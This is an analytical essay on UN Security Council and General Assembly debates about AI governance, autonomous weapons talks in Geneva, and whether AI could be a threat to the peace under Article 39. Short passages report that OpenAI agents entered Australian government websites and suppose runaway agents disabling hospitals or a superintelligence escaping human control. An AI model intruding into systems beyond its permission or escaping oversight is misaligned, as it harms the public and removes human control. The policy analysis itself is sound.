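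The United States convened the next formal meeting, in December 2024. In *Secretary-General Tells Security Council That ‘AI’ Must Never Equal ‘Advancing Inequality’*, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned that an AI arms race would encourage misunderstandings and mistakes, and that combining AI with nuclear weapons could be disastrous. He added that data centres' demand for energy, water and minerals was creating tensions between states.

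In September 2025 South Korea held the Security Council's first open debate on AI, in which states outside the Council could also speak. The computer scientist Yejin Choi told members that progress in AI was concentrated in too few companies and countries, and asked governments to invest in smaller, more adaptable systems that more people could afford to build (Mishra, *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council*).

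France brought the heads of leading AI companies before the Council on 23 September 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe and under control. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed ways for states to test frontier models and narrow agreements that every state could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Bengio named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as dangers. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he also asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting them. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face stressed AI's value in defending against cyberattacks.

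Common standards would suit Altman and Amodei in one respect, because large companies can afford to comply more easily than small ones. But shared reporting would expose their failures, so self-interest doesn't fully explain what they asked for.

Latvia convened the most recent debate, on 24 November 2026. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak reports that Guterres described three main risks:

- **Military use:** armed forces and armed groups are gaining increasingly autonomous weapons, and commanders may blame an algorithm when civilians die.
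- **Disinformation:** a forged voice or video could derail a peace process or incite violence.
- **An uncontrolled race:** commercial interests and rivalry between states drive development, while poorer countries have little say in technologies that will change their economies.

No binding decision followed any of these meetings. By March 2026, the only text the Council had adopted specifically on technology was an October 2024 presidential statement about scientific developments in general. Such statements require consensus but are not binding. According to Security Council Report, members removed a passage encouraging the secretary-general to cover scientific advances in reports on individual conflicts. They also removed a reference to the need to "anticipate" the effects of science, and kept only a commitment to take them into account.

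Latvia's ambassador said the Security Council did not intend to write global rules for AI and that this was the General Assembly's job, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*. Latvia and Greece instead set up an informal group of experts on emerging threats. A few interested members can start such a group without a vote, so no permanent member can veto it, but the group can't make decisions for the Council.

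### Why states disagree about common rules

The United States opposes any global system for controlling AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council in September 2026 that nobody can govern a technology they don't understand, and that governments should develop their own expertise and share good practices. He also said the US government's first duty was to make AI benefit Americans and protect their liberty, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. His point about expertise is reasonable, but it could equally support creating an international body to pool that expertise. The United States also leads in AI, so it has the most to lose from common limits.

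China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and international cooperation. He accused "certain major Powers" of seeking digital hegemony and argued that rival blocs would produce incompatible technical standards, which would make the world less safe. He also wanted countries to promote open-source AI. These proposals would help poorer countries as well as China, whose developers publish the best open-weight models but can't freely buy American chips.

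Britain and France want common rules. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments can't leave the protection of their people to private companies. In FCDO's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he asked for rigorous tests of frontier models, more openness from companies, stronger defences against misuse, and a single set of global principles. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, argued that AI's capabilities shouldn't advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the risks. He urged states to write rules together within the UN, according to the Xinhua report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* by 尚 and 谭 (2026).

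India is worried about both misuse and inequality. Its ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, said in November that terrorists could exploit AI and that manipulated data could mislead decision-makers. He also criticised states that use export controls and licences to gain strategic advantage, and said developing countries should have a say in how others build and regulate AI, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026). These concerns can conflict, because a control that keeps a dangerous capability from terrorists may also keep it from laboratories in poor countries.

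Russia has the most restrictive view of the Council's role. It questions whether AI as a broad subject falls within the Council's mandate, and wants each state to decide for itself how people should control AI. In October 2026 its ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, told the Council that scientific advances are neither good nor bad in themselves and threaten peace only in the wrong hands. He saw no convincing case for new limits on military AI, since existing international law applies to it, according to Mosregtoday's *Небензя*.

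Russia is more willing to act on civilian AI. In November a General Assembly committee approved, by 79 votes to 57 with 42 abstentions, a Russian resolution opposing the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reports that the text excludes military uses and goes to the full Assembly in December. Russia lags in frontier AI but uses AI-guided drones in Ukraine, so it would gain from wider access to AI and lose from military limits.

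#### Uses that serve peace

Speakers at these meetings also said AI can help peacemakers. Guterres mentioned software that predicts food shortages and displacement, finds landmines, and guides uncrewed vehicles that evacuate wounded people from places medical teams can't reach. India wanted the UN to use AI and satellite images for early warning of crises.

The UN mission in Libya has already used AI to hold online discussions with more than 1,000 people at a time, so mediators could hear from groups that peace talks often leave out. Peacekeepers also use a program called Unite Wave to search radio broadcasts in dozens of local languages for hate speech and false information.

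Several governments stressed that such tools can't make peace by themselves. SGGP's *Vietnam ready to join UN states in responsible use of emerging technologies* (2026) reports that Vietnam's representative said technology is only a support tool and can't replace political dialogue. Nebenzya likewise said no AI can build trust between parties to a conflict, according to TASS's *Pillars of international security remain relevant despite technological changes*.

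### Rules from the General Assembly and Geneva

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI, Resolution 79/239, on 24 December 2024. The resolution affirms that international law, including the UN Charter and the laws of war, applies to military AI at every stage from design to use. Russia voted against it. The resolution is a recommendation, so it creates no new duties. The Assembly has since begun regular discussions of military AI.

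Such discussions might eventually change the law. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* argues that states help form customary international law, which develops from what states do and accept as legally required, when they keep repeating ideas such as "meaningful human control". But states can repeat a phrase without accepting a legal duty, and Russia's explicit objection to new limits is evidence against a general rule.

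In Geneva on 21 November 2026, states reviewing the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed that a group of government experts should draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons within two years. The convention restricts weapons likely to cause needless suffering or harm civilians indiscriminately, and the agreement followed more than a decade of talks about autonomous weapons. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop".

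The Geneva decision gave supporters of a ban less than they had wanted. It leaves open whether the rules will be binding, although the experts can recommend that they be. In October, 163 states had backed a call in a General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument, and Guterres had hoped for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

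The main obstacle is that these talks work by consensus, so a single state can block a result. The United States had proposed five years of work on non-binding guidelines, and Russia and Israel also opposed binding rules. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) notes that consensus produced a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1995. Few armed forces had anything to give up then, but several are already investing heavily in autonomous weapons.

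Supporters could also leave the forum, as opponents of landmines did in the 1990s when they wrote the Ottawa Convention without the major military powers. The United States never ratified that treaty but gradually stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stocks, so a treaty can influence a state that stays outside it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would still not cover much of the AI used in current wars. Programs such as Maven recommend targets to people who then approve the strikes, so rules for weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves would probably not apply to these programs.

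### Whether AI could qualify under Article 39

The NYU center calls the meaning of AI for Article 39 "underdeveloped". When states call AI a threat, they rarely say whether they mean a particular attack, a continuing rivalry or AI in general, and the Council's practice supports a different answer for each about whether it counts as a threat to the peace.

#### A particular use or incident

The Security Council could find that a serious enough incident involving AI threatens peace and security without needing a new theory of AI. If an armed group used a model to make a pathogen and released it, or a state used AI agents to shut down a neighbour's power grid during a crisis, the Council would judge the epidemic or the attack, as it has judged epidemics and attacks before.

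The NYU center objects that the Council's founders designed it to deal with identifiable actors, while AI can hide who is responsible. The Ebola resolution partly answers this objection, because the Council found a threat although nobody had started the outbreak on purpose. The Council could do the same if runaway agents were disabling hospitals in several countries and nobody knew who had launched them. Knowing who was responsible would matter more when the Council decided how to respond, because it can't impose sanctions on an unknown attacker.

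The known incidents of 2026 were much smaller. OpenAI's agents entered Australian government websites, but the United States and Australia are allies, and Australia dealt with the breach through its own parliament and regulators. At most, the breach was a situation that might lead to friction between states, which the Council could have investigated under Article 34. A similar intrusion into a Chinese military network during a crisis over Taiwan would be a much stronger case for finding a threat to peace.

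States have been cautious about calling even serious digital attacks threats to the peace. Albania broke off relations with Iran over a cyberattack in 2022 and informed the Council, but Security Council Report found that few letters of this kind mention Article 39. In September 2024 the Council held an emergency meeting after communication devices exploded across Lebanon, killing and injuring people. Lebanon described the explosions as a cyberattack, and several Council members discussed the digital side of the attack, but the meeting did little to clarify when such an attack legally counts as a threat to the peace.

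A permanent member could also veto an Article 39 finding that blamed it or one of its companies, because the Charter doesn't require parties to a dispute to abstain from those votes. It does require them to abstain from decisions on the peaceful settlement of the dispute, including those under Article 34, though members have often ignored this rule.

The Council could more easily deal with AI in wars that it already considers threats. It did this with small arms, banning arms sales to the parties in particular wars between its first debate on small arms in 1999 and its first general resolution on them in 2013. It could likewise add targeting software or self-steering drones to an arms embargo without deciding anything about AI as a whole.

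#### A condition such as an arms race

Resolution 1540 shows that a lasting condition can be a threat to the peace. In September 2025, Morocco suggested that the Security Council consider a similar approach to AI in the hands of terrorists and other non-state actors. This is the condition the Council is most likely to find a threat to the peace, because all five permanent members fear such groups.

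Resolution 1540 already covers part of the danger. It requires states to prohibit non-state actors from developing biological weapons, whatever tools they use, so the duty also applies when someone designs a pathogen with AI. A new resolution could add duties for AI developers, such as testing models for dangerous biological knowledge before release. It would be harder to write than Resolution 1540 because AI models have millions of lawful users, whereas private groups have no lawful use for biological weapons.

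An AI race between great powers is also a plausible threat in principle, because it could lead to a preventive war before anyone had misused a system. Article 39 allows the Council to act before fighting starts. A race for superintelligence is the kind most likely to lead to war, but the evidence that China is in one is weak, so members could reasonably dispute that such a race exists.

Even with better evidence, it would be hard to get the Security Council to declare AI a threat to the peace. The Council never made such a declaration about the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, which was a more obvious danger. It did act against weaker states. In 1998, for instance, it condemned nuclear tests by India and Pakistan and told both to stop developing nuclear weapons. The leading competitors in AI are permanent members, so they could veto any finding that criticised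 them.

#### The technology as such

The Council has no good precedent for treating a whole field of technology as a threat. Resolution 1540 concerns the spread of particular weapons, not nuclear physics or microbiology, and the Ebola resolution concerns only the extent of one outbreak. A finding that AI itself threatens the peace would also cover the software that finds landmines, the UN's own programs and the model Hugging Face used to defend itself.

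Such a finding would also give the Council little to order. Binding measures require someone to do something or stop doing it, and the threat should end when they comply. The Council could order a state to shut down a dangerous project or stop supplying an armed group, but it could hardly order every state to give up AI. If it asked only for safer AI, it would have to say which systems or practices were unsafe, and the finding could then name those instead of AI in general.

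Nebenzya reaches a similar conclusion by treating technology as a neutral tool, but the legal argument doesn't depend on that view. Under Dafoe's theory, the threat would be the competition between states, which the Council could name as such. Someone who fears that a superintelligence will escape human control could ask the Council to act against the development of systems that nobody can reliably stop. The Council would then be making a finding about one class of AI, and inspectors would know what to look for.

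The Council could still call AI as a whole a threat if nine members agreed and no permanent member voted against it. The Council's findings are political, and no court routinely reviews them. But governments would not know from such a broad finding which uses to stop, and the Council would have no way to decide when the threat had ended.
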